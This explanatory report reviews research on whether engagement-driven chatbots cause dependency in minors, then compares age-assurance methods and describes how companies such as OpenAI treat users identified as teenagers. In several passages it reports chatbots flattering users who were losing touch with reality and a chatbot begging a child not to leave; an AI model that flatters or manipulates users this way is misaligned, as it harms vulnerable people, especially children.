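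*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it intensively at the start tended to confide in chatbots more by the end. Those still heavily involved spent less time with people and had lower wellbeing. But the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, social contact and wellbeing at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others first and then turned to the app. Use at the start was not directly associated with wellbeing a year later. About a quarter of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI by then.

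A much smaller study, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), examines dependency more directly. It followed up 114 adults a year after a trial in which some had used general-purpose chatbots or the companion Pi for emotional conversations. Five weeks of these conversations had increased attachment but not dependency. A year later, people who used AI to manage their feelings had higher scores for problematic use, and using it for this purpose was more closely linked to those scores than how often they used it. However, the researchers measured problematic use only at the end, so some people may have had the problem before the trial. They also dropped the scale's questions about failed attempts to cut down and anxiety without access, which are two of the better signs that someone cannot stop, because a separate questionnaire covered similar ground.

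Companion chatbots are not always habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a randomised study in which a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the study, word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

### Evidence on minors

All the randomised trials described so far involved adults. In a September 2026 review, Nagata and colleagues describe longitudinal evidence on adolescents as "especially limited". They cite one study on anxiety and depression, *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), which is also the source of the 17% and 24% dependence figures for Chinese adolescents.

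The researchers questioned 3,843 adolescents in the spring and autumn semesters of 2022. They used a cross-lagged model, which tests whether each of two things predicts later changes in the other. In simplified form:

$$D_2 = a\,D_1 + b\,M_1 + e_1 \qquad\qquad M_2 = c\,M_1 + d\,D_1 + e_2$$

$D$ is dependence on AI and $M$ is anxiety or depression, measured in spring (1) and autumn (2). The terms $e_1$ and $e_2$ are everything the model leaves out. Each equation includes the earlier level of the outcome it predicts, so $b$ measures whether distressed adolescents later became more dependent than their earlier dependence would suggest, and $d$ measures whether dependent adolescents later became more distressed than their earlier distress would suggest. The researchers found a positive $b$, but $d$ was not statistically significant. Distress apparently led to dependence because adolescents wanted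 escape or company, while wanting entertainment or practical help did not explain the link.

This is good evidence that reverse causation is a real problem, but weak evidence about today's chatbots. Both rounds took place in 2022, ChatGPT came out only in late November that year, and "AI" included voice assistants such as Siri. The researchers concluded that excessive panic about AI dependence was unnecessary, which may have been true of voice assistants. The study also cannot rule out other causes, such as bullying that began over the summer, or harm that takes less or more than one semester to appear.

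### The people who reported severe harm

Averages can hide rare but severe harm, so the 391,562 messages from 19 people studied by Moore and colleagues are valuable despite the small sample. The researchers advertised for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and also found participants through journalists and the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. In one of the three cases they summarise, the user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

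The logs record what the chatbots wrote and when, which makes them much more reliable than memory. They show, for example, that the chatbots often flattered people who were losing touch with reality. It is less clear what would have happened without the chatbots, because some of these people might have become deluded anyway. It would help to compare their logs with those of people who talked to a chatbot just as intensively and came to no harm. If the chatbots were equally sycophantic to both groups, sycophancy alone could not explain why only one group was harmed. The comparison would also need to include young people.

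*DelusionEval* (2026) isolates the chatbot's part in such conversations by having newer models write the next replies in 677 conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals. The models still showed behaviours characteristic of these spirals. Because every model received the same histories, differences between their replies could not come from differences between users. The test does not show how a user would have responded, so it is evidence of how chatbots behave but not of how that behaviour affects users.

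### What young people may gain

An assessment of harm should also count benefits, because keeping children away from chatbots removes both. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness, and according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, it did so about as much as talking to a person. Kirk and colleagues found that conversations with a warmer chatbot improved people's mood slightly more, though the benefit faded over the month. Even brief relief may be valuable to a child who can't tell anyone at home about being bullied.

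Support without judgement can also be a first step towards asking someone for help, and earlier surveys found that some teenagers valued AI companions for this. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found that students who felt supported by a chatbot in the second of three surveys were less lonely in the third. However, feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The benefit was larger and the associated risk smaller for students who already had good support from people, who may need a chatbot's support least.

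Teenagers can also use a chatbot to practise an apology or an invitation, as one of the forum users did before speaking to a crush. But this may prepare them poorly for talking to people, who can get bored or offended when a chatbot never does. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) quotes a researcher who calls moments of social connection in the teenage years "little building blocks" for later relationships. This is a plausible reason why an effect could matter at 14 even if it would be trivial at 40. The effect could also be good, since a shy teenager who gains the courage to talk to classmates could benefit for years.

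The evidence for these benefits has the same weaknesses as the evidence for harm. It is mostly short-term, and much of it concerns adults or companion apps.

### The comparison with social media

Researchers have argued for over a decade about how social media affects teenagers, and they still disagree despite having far more data than exists on chatbots. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski estimated that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing. Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge reply that such averages hide larger effects on some groups, particularly girls who use social media heavily, which could be true even if the average effect is small.

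Zhao and colleagues note that, in trials, people who gave up social media for a while spent more time on offline social activities and felt somewhat better. Their own results for AI are similar for social contact but not for wellbeing.

Chatbots should be easier to study than social media. A girl who leaves Instagram while all her friends remain may feel left out, so a trial on individuals can miss the benefit of everyone leaving together. This is much less of a problem with ChatGPT, because a conversation with it usually involves nobody else. A trial on individuals should therefore come closer to measuring the full effect. A family may also find it easier to change its chatbot habits without waiting for the rest of the class.

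The history of social media therefore doesn't settle whether engagement-driven chatbot design causes dependency in young users, but it suggests that another ten years of surveys asking teenagers how much they use a product and how they feel wouldn't either.

### Acting before proof

Some people argue that the deaths of teenagers such as Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine justify action without waiting for trials. This argument has some force because studies can miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one in every 10,000 teenage users, a study of 4,000 teenagers would probably include no cases, but there would be 1,000 among ten million users. Regulators don't normally require a medicine to harm the average patient before they act on a rare and dangerous side effect.

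However, a death after long use of a chatbot does not prove that the chatbot caused it, since a teenager may turn to a chatbot because they are already in despair. ITIF's warning about earlier panics over television and video games is also relevant, because legislators would have restricted many harmless things if every frightening case justified any restriction.

How much evidence a measure needs should depend on what would be lost if the fear turned out to be wrong. A company loses little by stopping a chatbot from begging a child not to leave, and the child loses nothing, so a few serious cases and a plausible mechanism are enough. Barring all minors from general-purpose chatbots would take away homework help and leave some with no one to talk to, so it needs much stronger evidence. Many American legislators have already decided not to wait for more evidence. The Virginia Division of Legislative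 Services counted around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, of which 16 became law.

### How well each claim holds up

It is established that some companies select for engagement, and well supported that this selection changes how their chatbots behave.

Design can increase use, and the evidence is strongest for companion apps and for adults. Features such as ChatGPT ending its replies with a question probably increase use too, but the trials have not measured this.

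The evidence that chatbot use causes dependency is weak. Trials show that a warm chatbot makes adults somewhat more attached to it, and that giving up AI makes them slightly less lonely. They have not shown that chatbots leave people unable to cut down their use and worse off as a result. The trials were short, and the one that asked people to give up AI recruited only those willing to stop, so the trials are also weak evidence that chatbots are safe.

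The claim that engagement-driven design causes dependency remains largely untested in minors. There are good reasons to expect stronger effects in teenagers than in adults, and there are credible individual accounts of harm, but the best longitudinal study found that distress came before dependency.

A company could test the effects of engagement-driven design by removing unrequested praise, teasers at the end of replies and claims of friendship for a random half of its teenage users, with their and their parents' consent, and leaving the product unchanged for the rest. The trial would remove these features rather than add them because giving children a more manipulative chatbot would be unethical. After six months, independent researchers could compare the two groups' sleep, school attendance, friendships and success in cutting down their chatbot use. Companies already have the users and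 testing systems to do this.

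## How a service can establish a user's age

A company that wants to give teenagers a more cautious chatbot first has to know which users are teenagers, and it can find out in several ways. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (2026), a review of 85 publications, distinguishes the evidence, the component that evaluates it, the resulting claim about age, and the decision that follows. A selfie and a passport, for example, can both lead to the claim "over 18". The company may then use that claim to decide whether to admit someone, or only how the chatbot talks to them.

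| Method | What goes in | Who sees it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A typed birth date or a ticked box | The service | The age the user claims |
| Identity document | A passport or licence, often with a selfie | The service or a checking company | "Over" or "under", sometimes the full birth date |
| Facial age estimation | A selfie or short video | A checking company, or only the user's device | An estimated age, or "over" or "under" |
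| Age inference | Messages, hours of use, account history | The service | A probability or an age bracket |
| Age signal | A birth date entered when someone sets up a device or account | The maker of the operating system or app store | An age bracket, sent to the app |
| Cryptographic proof | A signed digital credential stored on a phone | The issuer, when it creates the credential | Proof of "over 18" and nothing else |

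### Self-declaration

Typing a birth date takes a few seconds and reveals little, but it works only if the user is honest, and many children below the official minimum age already use chatbots. Adults have little reason to pose as children, so a company can usually believe users who say they are minors. It needs further evidence mainly about everyone else, because a 12-year-old has an obvious reason to claim to be 18.

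### Identity documents and existing records

*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of age verification. In the first, the user photographs a passport or driving licence, or holds it against a phone that reads its chip. The user often takes a selfie too, so that the checker can confirm the document is theirs. The checker reads the birth date and sends the service a result. In the second, the user logs in to a bank, mobile operator or government agency that already knows their age and confirms it.

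Passport checks and bank checks are both highly accurate because they rely on official records. A company that checks a passport sees the holder's name, document number and face, though it needs only their age. A bank already has such details, but it may learn which chatbot the customer uses and when. The bank may also send the service more than it needs, such as a full birth date.

Document checks suit a limit of 18 much better than a limit of 13. In Germany, for example, the law requires people to have an identity card only from the age of 16, so many 13-year-olds would have nothing to show. A document check also fails if a child borrows an older person's document and the service doesn't compare the child's face with the photo.

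*AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) reported that OpenAI was already using Yoti, an age-checking company that can ask users for a photograph or an identity document.

### Facial age estimation

Developers train age-estimation software on photographs of people whose ages they know. When a user takes a selfie, the software estimates their age from features such as skin texture and bone structure, without needing to recognise them. The service compares the estimate with a threshold age, and the company running the check should then delete the image. Some systems run entirely on the user's phone, so the image never leaves it.

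No system estimates every age correctly, so a service has to choose its pass mark carefully. In an invented example, suppose that the software is right on average and that its errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 3 years. The chance that a person of true age $A$ passes a mark of $T$ is

$$P(\text{pass}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{T - A}{3}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a 16-year-old and a pass mark of 18, the bracket is 2/3, and the chance of passing is about 25%. The table gives the results for other ages and pass marks.

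| True age | Pass mark 18 | Pass mark 21 | Pass mark 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 16 | 25% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 17 | 37% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 75% | 37% | 5% |
| 25 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Raising the pass mark from 18 to 21 reduces the share of 16-year-olds who pass from 25% to about 5%. But 63% of 20-year-olds, who are adults, then fail and need a second check, such as an identity document. At a pass mark of 25, almost no 16-year-olds pass, but half of people aged exactly 25 fail. The gap between the legal limit and the pass mark is called a *buffer*. A larger buffer excludes more minors but also sends more adults to the second check.

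### How accurate facial estimates are in tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, runs the main public test of software that estimates age from photographs. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST tries them on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The most accurate algorithm that NIST tested in 2014 was wrong by 4.3 years on average.

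*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, updated August 2025) gives results for 33 algorithms. On immigration-office photographs of 18- to 24-year-olds, the algorithms' average error ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that average error is the wrong measure for an age limit, because it does not show how many estimates are far too high. The table below therefore shows, for five of the algorithms, the share of minors judged to be at least 25.

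| Algorithm | Boys aged 14–17 | Girls aged 14–17 | All 17-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (002) | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Regula (000) | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Yoti (003) | 0.8% | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| Neurotechnology (000) | 24.8% | 17.8% | 35.3% |
| Hzailu (001) | 34.1% | 36.1% | 52.2% |

The last column gives equal weight to both sexes and to six regions of birth. With the same pass mark, a service could admit one in fifty 17-year-olds or half of them, depending on which supplier it chooses.

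Even good algorithms make more large errors than a bell curve predicts. Regula's algorithm had an average error of 2.2 years for 18- to 24-year-olds, slightly less than the 2.4 years implied by the invented example. About 0.4% of 17-year-olds would pass a mark of 25 in the example, but 2.4% passed with Regula's algorithm.

NIST's photographs are also better than many selfies. Most of the algorithms did worse on border photographs, which officers take with a webcam, and the average error of Yoti's latest entry rose from 3.3 to 4.3 years. NIST does not test the effect of disguises, make-up or repeated attempts after a failure. The results are therefore more useful for comparing software than for estimating how many teenagers would pass a check at home.

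Biometric age estimation is still improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May 2026 the lowest rate of wrong passes at an age threshold of 25 was 1.7%, give or take a percentage point.

Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial tested products with school pupils and volunteers. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* says the trial assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 companies and found them effective. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) gives detailed figures for estimating age from faces, which show how much that finding depends on buffers around the age limit. The best systems had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 years, but the combined results of six suppliers at a limit of 16 were much worse.

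| True age | Share accepted as 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |

These figures exclude two suppliers that performed consistently badly. The rejection rate for 16-year-olds is 8.5% in the report's text but 13.9% in its table. If the software were equally likely to guess too high and too low, fewer than half of the 14- and 15-year-olds would have passed, however large the errors. Well over half passed, so the software tended to overestimate young teenagers' ages.

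The trial suggests using a buffer. It found that wrong passes at a limit of 18 "tend to zero" once the software estimates an age of 21 or 22. That seems optimistic compared with NIST's results, in which even the best algorithm estimated about one 17-year-old in fifty to be at least 25. NIST's sample covers more of the world, which may explain part of the difference.

### Differences by sex and skin tone

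Girls are more likely than boys to pass as adults. With the threshold set at 25, 30 of the 33 algorithms NIST tested wrongly passed a larger share of girls aged 14 to 17 than of boys. The Australian trial also found that some systems were less accurate for female-presenting people close to an age limit. Girls may therefore be less likely than boys of the same age to receive the protection the check is meant to trigger.

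NIST compares people by region of birth instead of skin tone because it considers estimates of skin tone from photographs technically unreliable, and because software may respond to many other features of a face. The differences between groups can be large. Innovatrics' newer algorithm classified 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa as 25 or older, compared with 2% of girls born in Eastern Europe and 2% of boys born in East Africa. One of Dermalog's algorithms made the same error with 13% of the East African girls and 31% of the Eastern European girls. A company therefore has to test the particular product it buys on the people who will use it.

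One age-estimation algorithm submitted in February 2026 had average errors of 2.9 years for West African women and 2.5 years for West African men, the lowest so far for both groups, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

The Australian trial measured skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight. The average error in estimated age was 2.55 years for the two lightest types, 2.60 for the middle two and 3.01 for the two darkest. The Age Check Certification Scheme concluded that this was not significant evidence of disparity, because no group's error differed from the overall average by more than roughly a fifth, the limit the scheme had chosen.

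That limit is generous, since the error for the darkest group was 18% higher than for the lightest. It also applies to average error, so it cannot show whether more dark-skinned children pass or more dark-skinned adults fail. The same report also notes that people with darker skin were wrongly passed more often. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that a Guardian analysis found lower accuracy for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background. The trial had too few Indigenous participants to establish whether accuracy is lower for them.

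### Age inference from behaviour

A chatbot company can infer a user's age from information it already has, such as what the user writes and when they are active. A model trained on accounts of known age estimates the probability that the user is a minor, and the company flags accounts whose probability is above a chosen threshold. OpenAI calls its version age prediction.

Conversations probably reveal more about age than most browsing does. A boy may mention his year at school or ask how to persuade his mother to let him go to a party. But a chemistry teacher writing a quiz or a father checking his daughter's fractions may also look like a pupil. Lueks and colleagues know of no clear data on how accurate age inference is, and doubt that behaviour can usually distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old.

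Even a model that sounds accurate can wrongly flag many adults, because most users are adults. In another invented example, 10% of a service's 1,000,000 accounts belong to minors. The company can choose a moderate setting, which catches 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults, or a strict one, which catches 98% of minors and wrongly flags 15% of adults.

| | Moderate setting | Strict setting |
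|---|---|---|
| Minors flagged | 90,000 | 98,000 |
| Minors missed | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 45,000 | 135,000 |

The strict setting catches 8,000 more minors but wrongly flags 90,000 more adults, or about eleven for each extra minor. It also makes a flag less informative. The share of flagged accounts that really belong to minors is

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

where $p$ is the share of all accounts that belong to minors, $s$ is the share of minors the model catches and $f$ is the share of adults it wrongly flags. This comes to 67% at the moderate setting and 42% at the strict one. If only 2% of the accounts belonged to minors, it would be 27% even at the moderate setting. A company that reports only the share of minors it catches has therefore left out most of what an outsider needs to judge its system.

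Lueks and colleagues point out that age inference, unlike a single check, can run continuously, so it may detect when a child starts using an adult's account. It is also harder to get around with brief help from a relative, because it draws on the account's whole history.

New accounts, however, have no history. Biometric Update's *Accuracy minimums for age checks could bring big social in line* describes a test of social media platforms by KJR Labs, which had also run tests for the Australian trial. After Australia set a minimum age of 16, the testers opened 50 accounts and gave their age as 16. The platforms, which relied on their own profiling, did not ask for proof of age for any of them. A chatbot company that infers age from conversations will likewise have to decide how to treat new users until they have written enough for it to do so.

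Estimating age from a user's activity also gives a company a reason to collect and keep more of what people write. In a 2024 Australian survey cited by Lueks and colleagues, about 16% of adults were comfortable with a service tracking their activity to guess their age. About 38% were comfortable with a face or voice scan, and two thirds with showing an identity card.

### Age signals from operating systems and app stores

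Age signals let a family give a child's age once instead of to every app. A parent enters the child's birth date when setting up a phone or a child's account, and the operating system or app store saves it. When the child opens a chatbot app, the app requests an age bracket, receives something like "13 to 15" and applies the matching settings. Apple's Declared Age Range works broadly like this, and lets a parent share the bracket without sharing the birth date.

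The chatbot company learns very little, which is good for privacy, and it does not have to build its own age check. Apple or Google knows the birth date, but often knew it already. The age bracket is only as reliable as the information behind it, which may be a false birth date that someone typed in or, on some systems, the result of a face or document check. The app usually cannot verify the bracket independently.

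A device's age signal is less reliable when people share the device, because it describes the account rather than the person using it. Suppose a father sets up his family's only tablet with his own account. When his 12-year-old daughter opens ChatGPT on it, the tablet correctly reports that the account belongs to an adult, and ChatGPT treats her as one, even though nobody has lied or tried to get around the age check. Separate accounts for each family member would solve the problem only if everyone remembered to switch between them.

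An app store can pass a user's age bracket to an app it has installed, but people can also use most general-purpose chatbots through a website, which receives no bracket unless the browser and the operating system are both built to send one. A girl whose phone lists her age as 14 may therefore get the teenage version in the app and the ordinary version on a library computer. The company can apply her bracket in both places if she logs in to the same account, but not if she opens a new account or uses the chatbot without one.

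This gap matters more for general-purpose chatbots than for phone-only apps, because many pupils write essays on laptops. Age signals also give Apple and Google more power, and the makers of small or open-source operating systems could find them difficult to provide.

### Proofs that reveal only "over 18"

A person who shows a passport to prove that she is over 18 also reveals her name, nationality and exact birth date. Cryptography can separate the one relevant fact from the rest. First, a government agency or another trusted issuer checks her age and puts a digital credential in a wallet app on her phone. The credential contains her details and a digital signature, which anyone can check came from the issuer. When a chatbot asks for proof of age, the wallet does not send the credential. It sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information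 that makes it true. The statement is that the phone holds a credential $m$ and a signature $\sigma$ for which

$$\text{Verify}(k, m, \sigma) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad b(m) \le \text{today} - 18\ \text{years}$$

Here $k$ is the issuer's public key, which the service uses to recognise the issuer's signatures, and $b(m)$ is the birth date in the credential. The first condition means that the signature is genuine, and the second that the holder is at least 18. The service learns that both conditions hold, but does not see the birth date, the name or the signature.

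Lueks and colleagues say that a private system needs three properties. It should reveal only the necessary fact. The issuer should not be able to find out where people use their credentials, so that a bank, for example, cannot learn which of its customers use a chatbot. The service should not be able to use the proofs to recognise a returning user.

Not every system that promises privacy has all three. A simpler design gives each phone a batch of single-use tokens, like numbered vouchers that say "over 18". Each number is different, so a service cannot use the tokens to recognise a returning user. But the issuer knows which numbers it gave to whom, so it and the service could identify her by comparing records. Lueks and colleagues found that the simplified wallet being tried in five European Union countries in March 2026 did not guarantee that people's uses of it would remain unlinkable.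 Google has proposed a method that works directly with the data in modern passports and identity cards. Lueks and colleagues describe it as highly complex, and other cryptographers had yet to verify it.

Even a perfect proof shows only that the phone holds an adult's credential, not who is holding the phone. Lueks and colleagues would let an issuer base a credential on a facial age estimate. According to the Australian trial, this is unsuitable because a credential should attest to a fixed fact and an estimate is only a probability. The trial's position is more persuasive, since a 16-year-old mistaken for an adult in one selfie could otherwise use the resulting credential for years.

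### How people get round age checks

Children can get round every method to some extent. They may use an account or device that an adult has set up, get an older person to complete the check, or appear to be in a country that does not require one. If a service checks only once, an older person's help on that one occasion can give a child access for years. Frequent checks make this harder but annoy other users.

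Given (2026), in *Australia has already banned social media for under 16s*, writes that many Australian children reported fooling social media face checks, sometimes with help from siblings or even parents. She also cites the regulator's March 2026 report, in which data from parents showed that 70% of children still had active accounts.

That figure does not measure the accuracy of the technology, since the KJR Labs test suggests that some platforms were not asking for proof of age at all. The figure also concerns social media, which children have a stronger reason to rejoin because their friends are there. A boy who mostly wants help with his history essay may not bother to get round a chatbot's age check, particularly if the version for teenagers helps him just as well.

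### Data breaches

Age checks can create collections of the documents that identity thieves want. In 2024, researchers found that login details for AU10TIX, an identity-checking company used by several large platforms, had been exposed online for more than a year. In October 2025, the messaging service Discord said that attackers had breached one of its customer-service contractors and might have exposed photographs of identity documents that about 70,000 users had sent in to appeal decisions about their age.

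The Discord case shows a risk of false flags. An adult whom a model wrongly classifies as a child may have to upload a passport to correct the mistake, so less accurate systems collect more passports. In the example above, the moderate setting would wrongly flag 45,000 adults, and the strict setting three times as many.

Many companies promise to delete the data at once. Yoti, for example, says it deletes each face image immediately and passes on only the result. Users usually cannot verify this, and an age-checking company's promise does not cover an email attachment sent to a contractor. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights worries more about smaller AI companies than about OpenAI, which regulators and journalists watch closely. It notes that Character.AI's terms allow the company to share user data with advertising partners.

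A strong argument for checking age on the device where possible is that an image kept on the phone cannot leak from a company's server, although the service then has to trust the device's result.

### Loss of anonymity

People tell chatbots things that they would not post under their own names. A woman may ask how to leave a violent husband, or a 16-year-old may ask whether he is gay. If the service has seen their passports, a breach or a court order could connect those questions to their names. Many users have already given a chatbot company an email address or a payment card, so their anonymity is limited, but an identity document is much harder to replace than an email address. People who are afraid of exposure may not ask at all.

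Support for age checks falls when people have to take one themselves. In a 2025 British poll cited by Lueks and colleagues, large majorities supported the checks in principle, but only 37% were willing to prove their age to use social media. The poll did not cover chatbots, but it suggests that a document check on every user would drive away many adults as well as children.

### Adults without documents

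An estimated 11% of American adults and 60% of 15- to 19-year-olds have no driving licence or similar photo identification, according to figures cited by Lueks and colleagues. Homeless people, migrants and foreign visitors are also more likely to lack whichever document a service accepts. If the 11% rate applied to the 45,000 adults wrongly flagged at the moderate setting, about 5,000 of them would have no such identification to correct the mistake.

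A face check helps some people without a licence, but it helps a 50-year-old much more than someone who has just become an adult. With the pass mark of 21 in the earlier example, most 20-year-olds would need a second check, and many people that age have no licence. A service can offer alternatives, such as a credit card or confirmation from a bank, but people without a licence may also be less likely to have these. Lueks and colleagues warn of a tiered system in which some people prove their age privately, others have to give up much more information, and a few cannot prove it at all.

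### Choosing between methods

Whether document checks work better than facial age estimates depends on how a service uses each method. Good face software that admits only users it estimates to be 25 or older stops nearly all 15-year-olds, while a document check that never compares the photograph with the user stops only those who cannot borrow a document. The blog Educated Guesswork questions the assumption, which people often make, that document checks are very effective and facial estimates are weak.

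Lueks and colleagues argue that, because people can get around both intrusive and unintrusive checks, it is better to accept slightly less reliable methods that do less harm. They prefer parental controls, then on-device checks, then credentials with strong privacy protection. For chatbots, this ranking is sensible on phones but weaker on laptops and shared computers, where their preferred methods work least well.

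A service can also combine methods. It might accept any user's claim to be a minor, use age signals and inference for everyone else, offer a face check to adults who object to being flagged as minors, and ask for a document only if the face check's estimate is close to the age limit. Most adults would never have to prove their age, though each step would let some minors through.

How strict the first step should be depends on what happens to the people it flags. A strict setting is probably worth it if it gives 135,000 adults a chatbot that is a little more careful about violence and romance, since most may hardly notice. It would be hard to justify if it locked them out until they uploaded a passport.

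## What chatbot companies do for users they identify as minors

A company that believes a user is under 18 can block the user, provide a restricted version, or allow access only through a parent's account. Most makers of general-purpose chatbots give teenagers a restricted version.

| Product | Policy on minors |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Restricted version for ages 13 to 17 |
| Gemini (Google) | Restricted version for teenagers, and access for younger children through a parent's Family Link account |
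| Meta AI (Meta) | Restricted assistant for teenagers, whose access to AI characters Meta suspended in early 2026 |
| Grok (xAI) | Open from 13, with a parent's permission until 18 |
| My AI (Snap) | Open from 13, like the rest of Snapchat |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Adults only |
| Character.AI (companion app) | No open-ended chat for under-18s since November 2025 |

Adults mistaken for teenagers get a more cautious chatbot from OpenAI but can lose their accounts with Anthropic.

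### How OpenAI decides who is a minor

OpenAI places users who give their age as 13 to 17 directly in ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched in August 2026. For everyone else, it relies on age prediction, which it began introducing in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model predicts age from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active and how they use ChatGPT over time. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics of conversation.

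The model estimates only whether someone is under 18, so a ten-year-old who claims to be an adult but is flagged as a minor would presumably get the version meant for teenagers.

OpenAI has given different accounts of how it treats users whose age is uncertain. In *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025), it promised to use the under-18 version whenever it lacked information or was unsure of someone's age. Three months later it promised only "a safer experience". OpenAI's latest explanation, reported in *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), is that an age prediction can take up to two weeks. Until then, users get some extra content protections, but weaker ones than in the teen version. A 13-year-old who signs up as a 19-year-old may therefore spend up to two weeks without the full protections, even though OpenAI has the least information about new accounts.

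OpenAI gave this explanation in response to a test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like young adolescents. Over seven days, during and after school hours, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats about locker combinations, puberty and middle-school homework. None of the accounts moved to the teen version. When the testers then wrote that they were 13, ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies but left the accounts classed as adult.

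A one-week test cannot show whether OpenAI would have identified these users after two weeks. OpenAI also has reason to want several signals, because a person who types "I'm 13" may be joking, writing a story or quoting a daughter. But an adult would lose very little by having the teen protections temporarily, so OpenAI could apply them as soon as someone says this and remove them if later evidence suggests the person is an adult.

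### Appeals and error rates

When OpenAI moves an adult into the teen version of ChatGPT, the user keeps their account and receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. They can ignore both and keep using ChatGPT with the teen restrictions. To remove the restrictions, they verify their age through Persona, an identity-checking company, which asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and tells OpenAI the user's date of birth or estimated age. OpenAI says it never receives the images.

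OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user passes an age check. This is good for adults' privacy, but if a 16-year-old passes by mistake, OpenAI will no longer look for signs of her real age.

A similar problem can arise when OpenAI removes the protections because it believes that a teenager has turned 18. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that the account holder and any linked parent get about a week's notice. If the date is wrong, only the teenager can correct it, by verifying their age. A parent who knows that their child is still a minor cannot do this for them, and the teenager may not want to.

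OpenAI's January and October statements give no error rates for its age-prediction system. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder, the system classed about 12% of minors as adults, at a time when ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. At that rate, about 12 million minors would get the adult version. The real number would be lower if many of them had given their true age, since OpenAI accepts that without a prediction.

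The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives an error rate of about 10% for ChatGPT's age detection in internal tests, without separating missed minors from wrongly flagged adults. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users. If about 900 million are adults, wrongly flagging 1% of them would affect nine million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were stuck in the teen version and objected to giving up more privacy to get out. The error rate dates from early 2026 or before, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

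### The link to adult content

OpenAI developed age prediction partly so that it could be less restrictive with adults. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports his defence of the plan after it drew criticism. OpenAI first planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then moved the planned launch to the first quarter of 2026.

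In January, OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed its plan to allow adult content in ChatGPT, The Decoder reports. They feared that sexual conversations would lead to unhealthy attachments. Engineers also found that training models on sexual material produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out, and some investors thought the likely income too small to justify the risk. The Next Web, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely in March. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

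The delay of adult mode makes age errors less harmful. In August, OpenAI was still blocking graphic erotic content for all users, according to its technical report *GPT-5.6* (2026). A teenager whom the system misses therefore gets the ordinary chatbot, which has looser limits on romance, violence and dieting but does not provide pornography. If OpenAI revives adult mode, the same 12% error rate will matter much more. OpenAI could reduce the danger by requiring a document check only for erotica, which would leave everyone else's use of ChatGPT unaffected.

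### What changes in ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, filters and interface features within the ordinary product. It restricts graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, extreme dieting advice, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Teenagers cannot turn off the main content filter. OpenAI also says it shows them no advertisements, which removes one reason for the company to prolong their conversations.

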